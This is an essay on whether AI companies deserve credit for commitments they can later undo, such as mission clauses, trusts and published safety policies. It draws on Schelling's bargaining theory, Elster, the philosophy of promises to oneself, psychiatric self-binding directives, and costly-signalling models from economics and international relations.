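# Revocable commitments by AI companies as evidence of good faith

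## What it means for a company to bind itself

A revocable commitment is one that some identifiable party can lawfully amend or end. Companies make them often. A company may write a public purpose into its founding documents, hand some of its votes to a trust, cap investors' profits, or publish a safety policy and pledge to follow it. In nearly every case, somebody keeps the legal power to change the terms later. Several AI companies have adopted such structures, and some have since loosened them. Their conduct has raised the question, as much ethical as legal, of how much moral credit (praise, trust or the benefit of the doubt) a company deserves for a commitment that someone can take back.

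Writers on commitment usually begin with book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs to go free. Ulysses hears the song, and everyone survives. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), quotes the philosopher Spinoza's account, in which the crew refused to untie Ulysses "in spite of all his orders and threats" and he thanked them afterwards.

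The story of Ulysses and the Sirens has three roles: the person who does the binding, the person who is bound, and the crew, who can untie the rope. Ulysses fills the first two. He arranges to be tied up while the water is calm and he knows what is coming, and once he hears the song he desperately wants to get loose. The plan works because the crew have wax in their ears, so the song cannot tempt them, and because they will share his fate if he gets his way. If they could hear the song, the rope would be of little use.

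Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, opens *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, with a question he likes to ask his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? He has ordered them to keep him tied to the mast, and now he orders them to release him. They know which order to follow because of Circe's warning. A company's directors have no such warning to rely on, and when they want to drop an old pledge, they may be giving in to temptation or correcting a mistake.

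### Schelling's house buyer

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make one's own later choice harder, more expensive or impossible. A commitment device is any arrangement that penalizes going back on a plan, such as a forfeitable deposit. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the modern theory in his work on bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

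Schelling's main example is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures and therefore has no reason to believe him if he simply refuses to pay more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, which is $2,000 more than it is worth to him. Any price above $16,000 would leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can now believe his refusal and must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

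Schelling then pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so he gains by accepting. On this account, most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to other people, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. A buyer can improve his position by betting with many people at once, since the seller would have to find and persuade them all. Schelling also imagined institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, and therefore gain nothing by giving way in any single case.

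Another of his buyers is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. If the directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent wins, because he has no power to concede. But the limit binds only the agent. The directors remain free to change it, so the commitment lasts only until their next meeting. Many corporate commitments work this way.

Two of Schelling's warnings apply to companies with a public mission. The first is that the other side will believe a commitment less if it can see room for judgment in the terms. The second is that a workable bargain has to name something people can observe, even if that is only a stand-in for what they care about. When a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", for example, nobody can reliably tell whether it has complied. A company's pledge to benefit the public has the same problem, but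 outsiders can check whether it has kept a pledge to publish certain test results before each product launch, though that pledge covers far less.

The theory doesn't require a good motive for making a binding commitment. The house buyer binds himself to put pressure on the seller, and the seller can still rely on the commitment.

### Elster's second thoughts

Elster approached the subject through weakness of will. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he defined self-binding as carrying out one decision now in order to raise the probability of carrying out another later. He set four further conditions. The act must start a causal process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count. It must be easier to perform than the later act would have been without it. It must be something the person does, not something he leaves undone. And it must not merely add to his later options.

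Elster's own examples show that a revocable commitment can meet these conditions. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still buy cigarettes the next morning, but he can no longer smoke without sarcastic comments. Elster thought such changes to the rewards of an action more useful in ordinary life than physical barriers, which people can seldom arrange. A commitment that a company can lawfully undo may therefore still bind it, provided that the commitment makes backing out worse for the company than it would otherwise have been.

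*Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, classifies the ways people bind themselves. They remove options, make them harder to choose, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist. People do this to guard against passion, changes in their own preferences, and the tendency to abandon a plan simply because time has passed. Company law mainly makes options harder to choose or delays them. A company can require a supermajority, a voting threshold above one half such as two thirds or 85 percent, to change a given rule, or it can require the consent of a particular body.

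By 2000 Elster had also retreated from his earlier view, which came close to treating constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the book, Elster (2000) credits the change to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found the remark "too stark" but closer to the truth than his old view. He added that Ulysses, besides binding himself, had put wax in his rowers' ears.

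Elster gives the argument in detail in *Ulises revisitado*, a self-critical essay on the same theme. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from moving troops to within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature agreed. The king had no part in writing that rule, so the assembly was binding him, not itself. Elster then takes a case that looks more like self-binding, in which 51 percent of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights and fears that the public will soon think differently. The majority can write the rights into the constitution and require a 67 percent vote to remove them. It gives up nothing it wants, and it binds the present minority and future majorities.

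On his account, real self-binding does happen. The Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Romania's assembly did not truly bind itself, because in 1991 it allowed the decisions of its constitutional court to be overturned. Even the Hungarian arrangement only made change difficult, because nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments, apart from a few international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

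*Ulysses Unbound* and the Seip remark both assume that a commitment is something a person takes on for himself. *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation from York University in Canada, disputes this, arguing that whether someone is committed often lies outside that person's control. If so, directors who join a company long after its founding can have its commitments without having chosen them, but it would not follow that they deserve praise for those commitments.

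### Who acts in a company

The law treats a company as a person, but it acts only through people. The founders set it up and file its charter, or certificate of incorporation, a public document that sets the company's purpose, classes of shares and voting rules. Stockholders own the shares and elect the directors, who oversee the business and appoint the executives who run it. Employees do the work. They can object or leave, but they usually have no vote unless they own stock.

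A company can change almost any commitment it makes, though some changes need other people's consent. Founders cannot foresee what a business will need in thirty years, so company law generally lets directors propose changes to the charter and stockholders approve them. The votes required depend on the charter and on state law, which for many American companies is Delaware's. A company can change a contract if the other party agrees, and it can ask a regulator for new terms on an undertaking. A published policy is the weakest of these commitments because the executives or directors who approved it can usually rewrite it at their next meeting.

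A reader can therefore learn little about how binding a commitment is from its text without knowing who holds the votes. Suppose a company's charter reserves a tenth of its revenue for safety research, and changing the clause takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. At the start the founders own 80 percent of the shares and control the board, so they can delete the clause whenever they like. A few years later the founders and outside investors each own half. The clause is now at its strongest, because neither group can remove it alone. After another round of fundraising the investors own 70 percent and elect the directors, and they can remove the clause over the founders' objections, although its wording has not changed since the start.

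In the last stage, different people hold the three roles. The founders adopted the clause, it constrains the people now running the company, and the investors can remove it. The investors would also gain the most money if the company stopped spending a tenth of its revenue on research, so they have a reason to remove the clause.

Elster's point about constitutions thus applies only partly to companies. A founder who writes a mission into a charter does bind other people, much as Elster's 51 percent majority did. But a company, unlike a society, can also be bound by institutions outside it. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes when a political community tries to bind itself to constitutional rules. For a company, much of the answer is courts, contracts and regulators, which already exist and which the company does not control.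 Schelling observed that a corporation's "right" to be sued, which looks like a burden, is the power to make a promise that others will accept. A company can go further and give a veto to an outsider who owns no shares, but, like Schelling's third party, anyone who can refuse consent can also be pressured to give it.

### Credit and good faith

People who argue about whether a company deserves credit for binding itself often mean different things by "credit". Some are asking whether adopting the commitment was admirable, which depends on what the founders knew, what they gave up and why. Later events can do little to change the answer. If the founders of the imaginary company sincerely gave up a tenth of its revenue, the investors' vote years later does not make that less generous.

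Others treat the commitment as evidence of what the people in charge care about, but that evidence may be weak. A company might adopt a public mission out of conviction, because it helps with hiring, or because it reassures regulators. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone uses a commitment tactic by calculation, instinct or accident.

Finally, giving a company credit can mean trusting it now. For that purpose, its motives may matter less than whether the commitment still binds it. In his essay, Elster distinguishes whether a constitutional rule in fact restrains people from whether anyone adopted it to restrain themselves, and he admits that his earlier book confused the two. It is easy to make the same mistake about companies. If a cynical board has given its veto to an outsider who turns out to be stubborn, the public can rely on the commitment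 without admiring anyone. The generous founders of the imaginary company deserve admiration, but by the end their clause offers almost no protection.

The moral and legal senses of good faith also need to be separated. In the moral sense, it means sincerely intending to keep a commitment. The legal duty of good faith that directors owe to the company requires them, roughly, to do what they honestly believe serves its interests and not to knowingly neglect their responsibilities. A director can satisfy that duty while voting to drop a pledge he never meant to keep, and may breach it by diverting company money, with the best of intentions, to a cause the charter does not allow. A court that finds a board acted in good faith has therefore not decided whether the company was sincere when it made its promises.

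Four views on whether a company deserves credit for a revocable commitment have serious defenders. The first is that it deserves none, because a commitment that its maker can undo binds no one. The second is that the commitment shows sincerity if the company gave up something significant to adopt it or would lose something significant by abandoning it. The third is that the option to leave can itself be a merit, provided the company has said in advance when it may leave, who decides and what it will lose by leaving. The fourth is that a company earns no credit for adopting a commitment, only for keeping it once that has become inconvenient.

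## The view that a commitment its maker can undo binds no one

People who give a company no credit for a revocable commitment are relying, often without knowing it, on an old argument about promises to oneself. The argument starts from how promises to other people work. Suppose Ann owes Ben $5 for a coffee. She can't cancel the debt just because she'd prefer not to pay, but Ben can cancel it by telling her the coffee was his treat. Philosophers call this release, when the person who is owed something frees the other from the obligation.

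Suppose Ann promises herself that she will spend less time on her phone this year. She is also the person entitled to see the promise kept. If the person entitled to a promise can waive it, Ann can waive hers at any time and for any reason. But someone who can drop an obligation whenever she likes does not seem to have one. So Ann's promise never bound her, even while she was keeping it.

A company that adopts a policy for itself looks a lot like Ann, because the directors who have to follow the policy can also vote to change it.

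### Hobbes's sovereign

Thomas Hobbes made this argument about rulers in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, makes the laws and can repeal any that trouble it. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign was never subject to them, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". He reasoned that anyone who can bind can also release, so a person with obligations only to himself has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes Hobbes alongside Kant, who thought a duty to oneself was contradictory if the self that imposes it and the self that bears it are the same in every sense.

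The modern version comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer's *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). Singer argued that anyone owed a duty has a matching right, that anyone with a right can waive it and so free the other party, and that people cannot free themselves from their own obligations. Someone who owed a duty to himself would have a right against himself and could therefore release himself, which the last premise rules out. Singer concluded that nobody has duties to himself, and that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing a determination to do it.

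Paul Schofield believes that people have duties to themselves, but not ones they can waive at will. He compares someone under a waivable duty to herself with a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

Hobbes's argument applies to the whole sovereign and not to its members, so it covers less of company life than it seems to. Rousseau held that the sovereign people cannot owe anything to itself, but that a single citizen can owe duties to the sovereign because he is only a part of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* explains. A chief executive or a minority stockholder is in the citizen's position. Within a company, Hobbes's argument applies only to a group with enough votes to undo the commitment. In the imaginary company, whose research clause takes a two-thirds vote to change, neither the founders nor the investors could release themselves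 while each group held half the shares.

### Bound until released

For commitments that one group really can undo alone, the best-known reply comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. He thought Hobbes had made a simple mistake, because a sovereign with the power to repeal a law still has to obey it until he repeals it. Cohen did grant that a ruler who can free himself at will cannot reasonably complain that he is unfree. Connie Rosati applied the same reasoning to promises. A friend who promises Ben a favour is obligated to do it even though Ben could waive the obligation at any moment, and nobody thinks Ben's power to waive it makes the promise empty. Rosati saw no reason to treat a promise to oneself differently.

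Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), extended this to duties to oneself in general and checked whether Hobbes's dictum is a truth of logic. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the dictum becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, where the diamond means "it is permissible that". This means that if a person may make an act permissible, the act is already permissible. As a counterexample, Muñoz may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, and if she agrees he may ride it to work, but he may not take it without asking. Similarly, a company's staff may not ignore a testing policy on Monday just because the board may amend it on Friday.

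But Muñoz also concedes that a duty may give someone no reason to do what he promised, and critics of companies will use this point. Suppose he has promised a friend a lift home from the airport and knows that the friend will happily release him if he phones. In his view, he has a duty to give the lift, but the duty gives him no reason to drive to the airport, only a reason not to leave the friend stranded without phoning first. He derives this from the principle, which he calls Stability, that the force of a reason for doing something cannot depend on the person actually doing it. He thinks that duties a person can waive for himself work the same way, because choosing to act against them is already a way of waiving them.

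If Muñoz is right, a safety policy that a board can quickly rewrite gives the board a reason to rewrite it before breaking it, but doesn't in itself give the board a reason to run the tests it promises. That may have some value to outsiders, who find out about the change if the company publishes it, but it is far less than most readers of a safety policy think they are getting.

In *Binding Oneself*, Janis Schaab rejects the concession. Schaab imagines Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother has mocked it, and who later blames himself. His self-reproach would make no sense if destroying the picture also released him from any duty to keep it, and the duty had never given him a reason to keep it. Schaab also notes that in the airport case, the duty vanishes only if the driver phones beforehand and the friend lets him off. A driver who simply stays at home has broken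 his promise, however easygoing the friend.

Much then depends on how hard it is to release oneself. Yuliya Kanygina, another philosopher who defends duties to oneself, compares self-release to consent, which counts only when a person gives it autonomously. She contrasts a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who injects herself after carefully concluding that the possible breakthrough is worth the risk to her health. Only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. Thomas Hill thinks that a promise to oneself can lapse in light of new information. Schaab proposes that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role, and can waive them only from within that role. A philosopher can't excuse himself from writing his paper because he wants to play video games, since that wish has nothing to do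 with his being a philosopher.

These conditions suggest a way to judge companies. A board that drops a test after learning that it never measured the intended danger resembles Hill's promiser with new information. A board that drops the same test because a rival is about to launch looks more like Schaab's philosopher with his video games. Yet either board will probably announce that circumstances have changed, and each decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, wrote that the real difficulty with promises to oneself is drawing a plausible line between releasing oneself and breaking one's word. She thinks philosophers can draw it. Outsiders can apply it to a company only if they know when the board decided, what it knew at the time, and whether it broke the rule before amending it. On any of these accounts, a company that ships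 a product without the promised tests before changing its policy has broken its commitment.

Defenders of self-promises also explain why people would want to make them. Rosati holds that they give people effective authority over their own lives. Jorah Dannenberg (2015), in *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, borrows Nietzsche's phrase "memory of the will" and treats a self-promise as a way to preserve one's values, which need not show mistrust of oneself. He also argues that a sincere promise to someone else always involves a promise to oneself. If so, a company's board does not promise in good faith when it makes a public pledge without any internal resolve to keep it.

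### Resolutions

Singer argued that promises to oneself are only resolutions, decisions meant to withstand later temptation. But keeping a resolution can be rational even if one owes it to nobody. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people need fairly stable intentions because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who reconsidered every plan at each new thought would finish very little. Bratman later proposed deciding whether to resist a temptation by asking whether the person would afterward be glad to have kept to the plan and sorry to have given in.

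Richard Holton developed the idea in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He describes resolutions as intentions that people form specifically to defeat desires they expect to have later, and weakness of will as giving up such an intention too readily. On his account, a resolute person mostly avoids reconsidering, because temptation tends to distort judgement and she would probably give in. She should still reconsider if the resolution no longer serves its purpose. A runner who has resolved to train every morning shouldn't reconsider when it rains, but should if she breaks her ankle.

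Competition is like the rain in this example. Any AI company writing a safety policy can foresee that rivals will move quickly and that investors will want products, so that pressure is a poor reason to reopen the policy. Discovering that the policy made its systems more dangerous would be a better reason. Bratman's test is harder to apply to a company than Holton's, because Bratman's relies on one person looking back. The directors who abandon a commitment may have sold their shares and left by the time anyone can tell whether abandoning it was a mistake.

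No one has grounds for complaint when someone breaks a resolution. If Ann gives up on her phone resolution by February, her friends may think her weak, but she has not wronged them. If a company publishes a resolution and then backs down, people can embarrass it, but they still can't say that it owed them anything.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known example of someone trying to make a resolution binding. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later changes his mind and asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him,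 and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self, not as the husband who asked for her promise.

Suppose he does turn conservative and asks his wife to consent. She has the power to do so, but she has promised him not to use it. The person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. If the middle-aged landowner is the same person as the young socialist, he can release his wife from her promise, she can consent, and the estate stays in the family. Hobbes's argument therefore applies again, this time to the wife's promise.

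The young man tries to prevent this by asking his wife to treat his later self as a different person. Parfit thought she could plausibly do so and regard herself as still committed to the man she had married, who is no longer there to release her. She would then be like the person in an example that Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, used against him. That person promises a friend to do something after the friend's death, and the dead friend can no longer release them. Schofield draws nearly the opposite lesson from the young man's case. He thinks that people owe it to themselves not to hamstring their later choices, so the young man may have wronged his older self by signing.

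A company can do what the nobleman did by giving an outsider a veto over changes to its mission. It doesn't need his doubtful claim about identity, because the directors who come to regret the arrangement may really be different people from the founders who made it. Whether those directors can release the outsider depends on whom she owes her duty to. If she promised the company that she would refuse changes, whoever runs it later can release her on its behalf. If she owes her refusal to the founders personally, or to the public under the terms of a trust, the new directors can ask her to agree to a change but have no authority to release her.

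### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness want to bind themselves as the fictional nobleman did. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person who is well instructs clinicians to overrule her if she refuses treatment during a future episode. It appeals especially to people with bipolar disorder, because in a manic episode they may feel better than ever and see no need for help.

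In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers to a larger online survey from 565 people in the UK who reported a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Self-binding directives were endorsed by 463 of them (82 percent), while 37 (7 percent) were ambivalent and 65 (12 percent) rejected them. Of those in favour, 411 (89 percent) gave as their main reason that their thinking and decisions become distorted when they are unwell. Ambivalent respondents mostly worried about how a directive would work in practice. Opponents shared that worry, and some also defended the validity of their thinking when ill or saw a threat to their human rights.

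The respondents chose to take part, and endorsing a directive in principle is easier than living under one. But the survey undermines the idea that people would accept such an arrangement only for others. It also explains why a psychiatric directive answers the release argument better than most corporate commitments do. Many of the patients had been through the change they were describing, and they were asking clinicians, who would not share the episode, to act on instructions given beforehand. When a new board votes to drop a founder's pledge, nobody has a comparable history for telling whether the directors' judgement has become distorted or they simply disagree with the founder.

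### To whom a company promises its mission

Whether anyone can release a company from its mission depends on whether the mission is a promise and, if so, to whom. A typical mission statement doesn't make this clear. "We will develop this technology for the benefit of humanity" could be a decision the founders announced, a term on which they sold shares, or a promise to everyone alive.

If a company's mission is a resolution, the company needs no release because it owes the mission to nobody. Stockholders who amend the charter are revising that resolution, and critics can ask whether they did so too readily. Published safety policies often come closest to being resolutions, including the pledge to pause development that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote in 2026. On a stricter reading, the mission is like the oaths that doctors and public officials swear. The Stanford Encyclopedia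 of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports a dispute about whether an oath has any recipient. Alida Liberman regards oaths as resolutions that allow no exceptions, while Kyle Fruh believes that they create a real obligation without a counterparty. If a company's mission is like an oath in Fruh's sense, nobody could release the company, and stockholders who vote to delete the mission are breaking that commitment.

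Suppose instead that the company promised its mission to its investors. They paid for their shares, which matters because English and American courts have traditionally enforced a promise only if the other side gave something of value for it. Investors can then release the company, but if it made the promise to each of them separately, two thirds of them can't waive it for the rest. The natural answer is that everyone who bought shares accepted a charter with a two-thirds rule, and so agreed in advance to be bound by such a vote. An amendment passed that way releases the company even from its promise to a stockholder who bought in because of the mission and voted against the change.

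But the investors are usually the people who would gain most from dropping the mission. Like Muñoz's friend at the airport, they are ready to release the company from its promise as soon as it asks. A promise to give away part of the profits offers almost no protection to anyone else if the company owes it only to the people who would otherwise receive those profits. Investors can make the promise stronger by giving a third party the right of release, an arrangement Kading also described. In a company, this means letting an outside body veto amendments.

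The remaining possibility is that the company promised its mission to the public, as the wording of many mission statements implies. In that case, stockholders cannot release the company from its promise, just as Ann's bank cannot forgive her debt to Ben. A vote to weaken the mission may therefore be lawful and still break the promise.

Philosophers who study promises would ask how the public came to hold such a right. Stephen Darwall argues that a promise, like a gift, depends on the other side's being free to refuse it, and nobody asked the public whether it accepted. This may not rule out the right, since Hallie Liberto describes promises to people who are absent or not yet identified, and thinks that acceptance can come after the obligation has begun. Others base the obligation on the expectations a promiser creates. On that account, a company owes most to the people it led to rely on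 its mission: employees who turned down better pay, donors, and perhaps legislators who held off regulating because they believed it would regulate itself.

Even if the public does hold the right, it can't meet to waive it, so somebody has to act on its behalf. The philosopher Albrecht has suggested that a parent who promises a young child a good education can accept the promise for the child. A company might claim to stand in for the public in the same way. But Albrecht allows this only where the promiser is already responsible for the other person, and a parent who could also waive the promise for the child could release themselves, like Hobbes's sovereign. The representative therefore has to be someone other than the company. For charities in the United States, the usual candidate is a state attorney general, and attorneys general played a similar role when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,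 restructured. A stockholder vote comes closer to releasing the company if such an official also agrees, though members of the public may doubt that the official's consent counts as theirs.

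## The view that costly commitments show sincerity even if they can be undone

A company may show sincerity by adopting a mission even if it can later release itself from it. On this view, outsiders should ask whether an insincere company would have taken on the cost of making the commitment, or the potential cost of abandoning it. The argument comes from economics and the study of war, where people often have good reason to lie and everyone else knows it.

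An AI company's announcement that it puts safety first reveals little by itself, because an insincere company can say the same thing as easily as a sincere one. Tingley and Walter (2011) observed that most models of bargaining treat verbal threats and promises as revealing little. One of their examples is a politician's promise to cut taxes once in office.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an expense can make a claim believable. Suppose that a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart at an interview. A degree costs the productive worker 0.75 in fees and effort, and costs the unproductive worker, who finds studying harder, 1.5. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, a degree raises a worker's pay by 1, which exceeds the cost only for productive workers. So only they graduate, and employers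 are right to pay graduates more.

Spence assumed that education added nothing to a worker's output, so employers learn from a degree only because some people find it harder to get than others do. If a degree cost everyone the same and was still worth getting, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing. Spence later described contingent contracts, in which a seller accepts terms that depend on what the buyer later finds out about the product. A warranty is one example, because it costs the maker of a reliable machine little and the maker of an unreliable one a lot.

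### Sinking costs and tying hands

The political scientist James Fearon applied these ideas to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). In his model, a defender knows how much it values something, such as a disputed territory, but a challenger doesn't. The defender may send a signal before the challenger decides whether to press its claim. If the challenger does, the defender either fights or gives way.

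Mobilising troops is the usual example of a sunk-cost signal, because the defender bears the expense at once, whatever happens next. A public threat is the usual example of a hand-tying signal, which harms the defender only if the defender backs down. Voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and then retreats, and political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

Of the two signals, only the public threat can change whether the defender later fights. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the defender has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs 8. Fighting is then worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the defender would rather give way and get 0. If it first spends 5 on a sunk-cost signal, fighting is worth −8 and giving way −5, so it still prefers to give way. If it instead makes a public threat that would cost it 5 to abandon, giving way is worth −5 and fighting is still worth −3,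 so it fights. More generally, a defender that values the territory at v, wins with probability p and has a cost of fighting c will fight if pv − c > 0. A sunk cost of m doesn't change this condition, because the defender loses m either way. An audience cost of m, which the defender bears only if it gives way, changes the condition to pv − c > −m.

A sunk cost can show what the sender is like without changing what the sender will want to do later, while tying hands can both show the first and change the second. The political scientist Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused.

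Fearon's first main result was that leaders in his model never bluff, meaning they never send a costly signal of either kind and then give way when challenged. A determined state is willing to send a bigger signal than a bluffer would risk, so the challenger takes a half-hearted signal as a sign of weakness, and a bluffer gains nothing by sending one. Fearon admitted that real leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, which the model does not predict.

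His second result was that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they face no penalty if nobody challenges them. But tying hands also makes war more likely. In the numerical example, the defender fights a war it would have avoided by keeping quiet. A company runs a similar risk if it sets a heavy penalty for dropping a testing rule. The penalty does no harm while the company is content with the rule, but it may keep the company following the rule even if the rule turns out to be useless or harmful.

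### When adopting a commitment separates companies

Suppose that looking responsible is worth 10 units to any company, through easier hiring, friendlier regulators and better press. To look responsible, a company has to adopt a commitment that it can later abandon for a fixed penalty. An insincere company has a 0.5 chance of eventually wanting to abandon the commitment, and a sincere one has a 0.1 chance.

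Suppose the insincere company has a 50% chance of leaving the commitment and the sincere company has a 10% chance. If leaving costs 12, their expected costs are 6 and 1.2. Both are less than the benefit of making the commitment, so both companies make it, and outsiders learn nothing about which is sincere. If leaving costs 30, the expected costs are 15 and 3. Only the sincere company still gains by making the commitment, so only it does.

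By the same arithmetic, the insincere company won't adopt the commitment if the exit price is above 20, and the sincere company won't if it is above 100. Between those figures, only the sincere company adopts it, so adoption shows which company is sincere. Above 100 neither does, so raising the exit price doesn't always make the commitment a better test.

The example assumes that a company that wants to leave will always pay to do so. Suppose instead that staying would cost it only 15, less than the exit price of 30, so it would rather stay. The insincere company then expects to lose only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so it adopts the commitment after all. Outsiders can no longer tell the two companies apart, but both keep the commitment.

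In practice, some sincere companies don't adopt a commitment and some insincere ones do, so adoption usually shifts an outsider's opinion without settling it. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are sincere and that 45 of those 50 adopt a commitment. If 30 of the 50 insincere companies adopt it too, an outsider should put the chance that any one adopter is sincere at 45/75, or 0.6, which is only slightly above the 0.5 she started with. If only 5 of the insincere companies adopt it, the chance rises to 45/50, or 0.9.

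Her opinion changes more when sincere companies are much more likely to adopt than insincere ones. They are one and a half times as likely in the first case and nine times as likely in the second. Her initial estimate of how many companies are sincere also matters. If only 20 of the 100 companies are sincere and the adoption rates are 90 and 10 percent, 18 sincere and 8 insincere companies adopt, so she puts the probability that an adopter is sincere at about 0.69.

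Outsiders can also misjudge how much it would cost a company to abandon a commitment. If the company's lawyers know that leaving will cost 12 while the public believes it will cost 30, an insincere company will adopt the commitment, and people will trust the company far more than they should.

### Stock, board seats and pledges

Stock that founders give to a charity is a sunk cost. They lose it whether they keep the mission or drop it, although giving it away leaves them with less to gain from a higher share price. The gift reveals sincerity only if it hurts an insincere founder more than a sincere one. Suppose the publicity is worth 10 and the gift costs 12. A founder who cares only about money won't make it. A founder who cares about the charity's work, and regards half the money as well spent, feels a loss of only 6 and goes ahead.

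Promising to give stock away later, as Anthropic's founders have done, doesn't fit either of Fearon's types. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) adds two more types by sorting signals by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does afterwards. One type is installment costs, which are fixed costs that fall due in the future. Some senders can't escape these costs, but others may stop paying, and Quek points out that those senders may need a hand-tying device to make the installments believable. A company's promise to spend a certain sum on safety research every year has this weakness.

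Quek's other new type is the reducible cost, which the sender incurs now and can offset later by following through. He gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. An AI company that builds a testing laboratory before promising to test its products is similar, because the laboratory makes the promise less expensive to keep and is largely wasted if the company breaks it. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model to support a related point about armies. Mobilisation can be a better choice than tying hands once its value as preparation in case deterrence fails is counted, although analysts often call it the less efficient signal.

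Ceding board seats combines both types. Founders who let outsiders elect directors lose some control immediately and make the mission harder to drop, because the new directors can refuse. Anthropic's trust shares, which allow disinterested trustees to elect most of its board, have both effects. If investors can take the seats back by a vote, the arrangement protects the mission only to the extent that the vote is hard to win.

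Mixed signals also weaken Fearon's result about bluffing. Branislav Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models mobilisation as an act that sinks costs and ties hands at once, since an army that has mobilised is more likely to win. In his model, some states bluff. This is a reason not to assume that a founder who gives up some control must be sincere, though ceding board seats isn't the same as mobilising an army.

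Publishing a pledge is an almost pure case of tying hands, because the company gives up almost nothing at the time and loses something only if it later breaks the pledge and someone punishes it for doing so.

### Whether audiences punish a retreat

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz used experiments in public opinion surveys to test whether the public punishes heads of government for backing down. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Respondents thought worse of the president who backed down. The effect appeared in a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating.

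Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. A leader who backs down may lose some support and still be better off than if he had fought. A company deciding whether to drop a pledge makes the same comparison. If keeping the pledge would delay a product by a year, a week of bad press is minor by comparison.

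Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that audience costs matter much outside surveys. A survey tells respondents directly about the broken threat, which news coverage may not. Snyder and Borghard picked the cases that looked most favourable to audience cost theory from the crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states.

In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields, landed a small force and then withdrew under American financial pressure. In the days after the ceasefire, 53 percent of Britons said they agreed with how Anthony Eden, the prime minister, had handled the crisis, though he should have lost support if voters punish leaders for empty threats. He resigned two months later because of ill health, and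 his party won a larger majority at the next election. In September, 49 percent had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent had been in favour, so many voters were probably glad that he had backed down.

President Jimmy Carter did suffer politically during the Iran hostage crisis, when he threatened force and, apart from a failed rescue attempt, didn't use it. But 58 percent of Americans already said in January 1980 that he should have acted more strongly, and he didn't threaten military action to free the hostages until April. Snyder and Borghard concluded that voters blamed him for a weak policy and cared little about the gap between his words and his actions.

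Defenders of the theory have pointed out a limitation of this approach. Leaders who fear punishment will avoid making threats they can't carry out, so audience costs may work without leaving much trace in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard replied that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can see what happens to those leaders.

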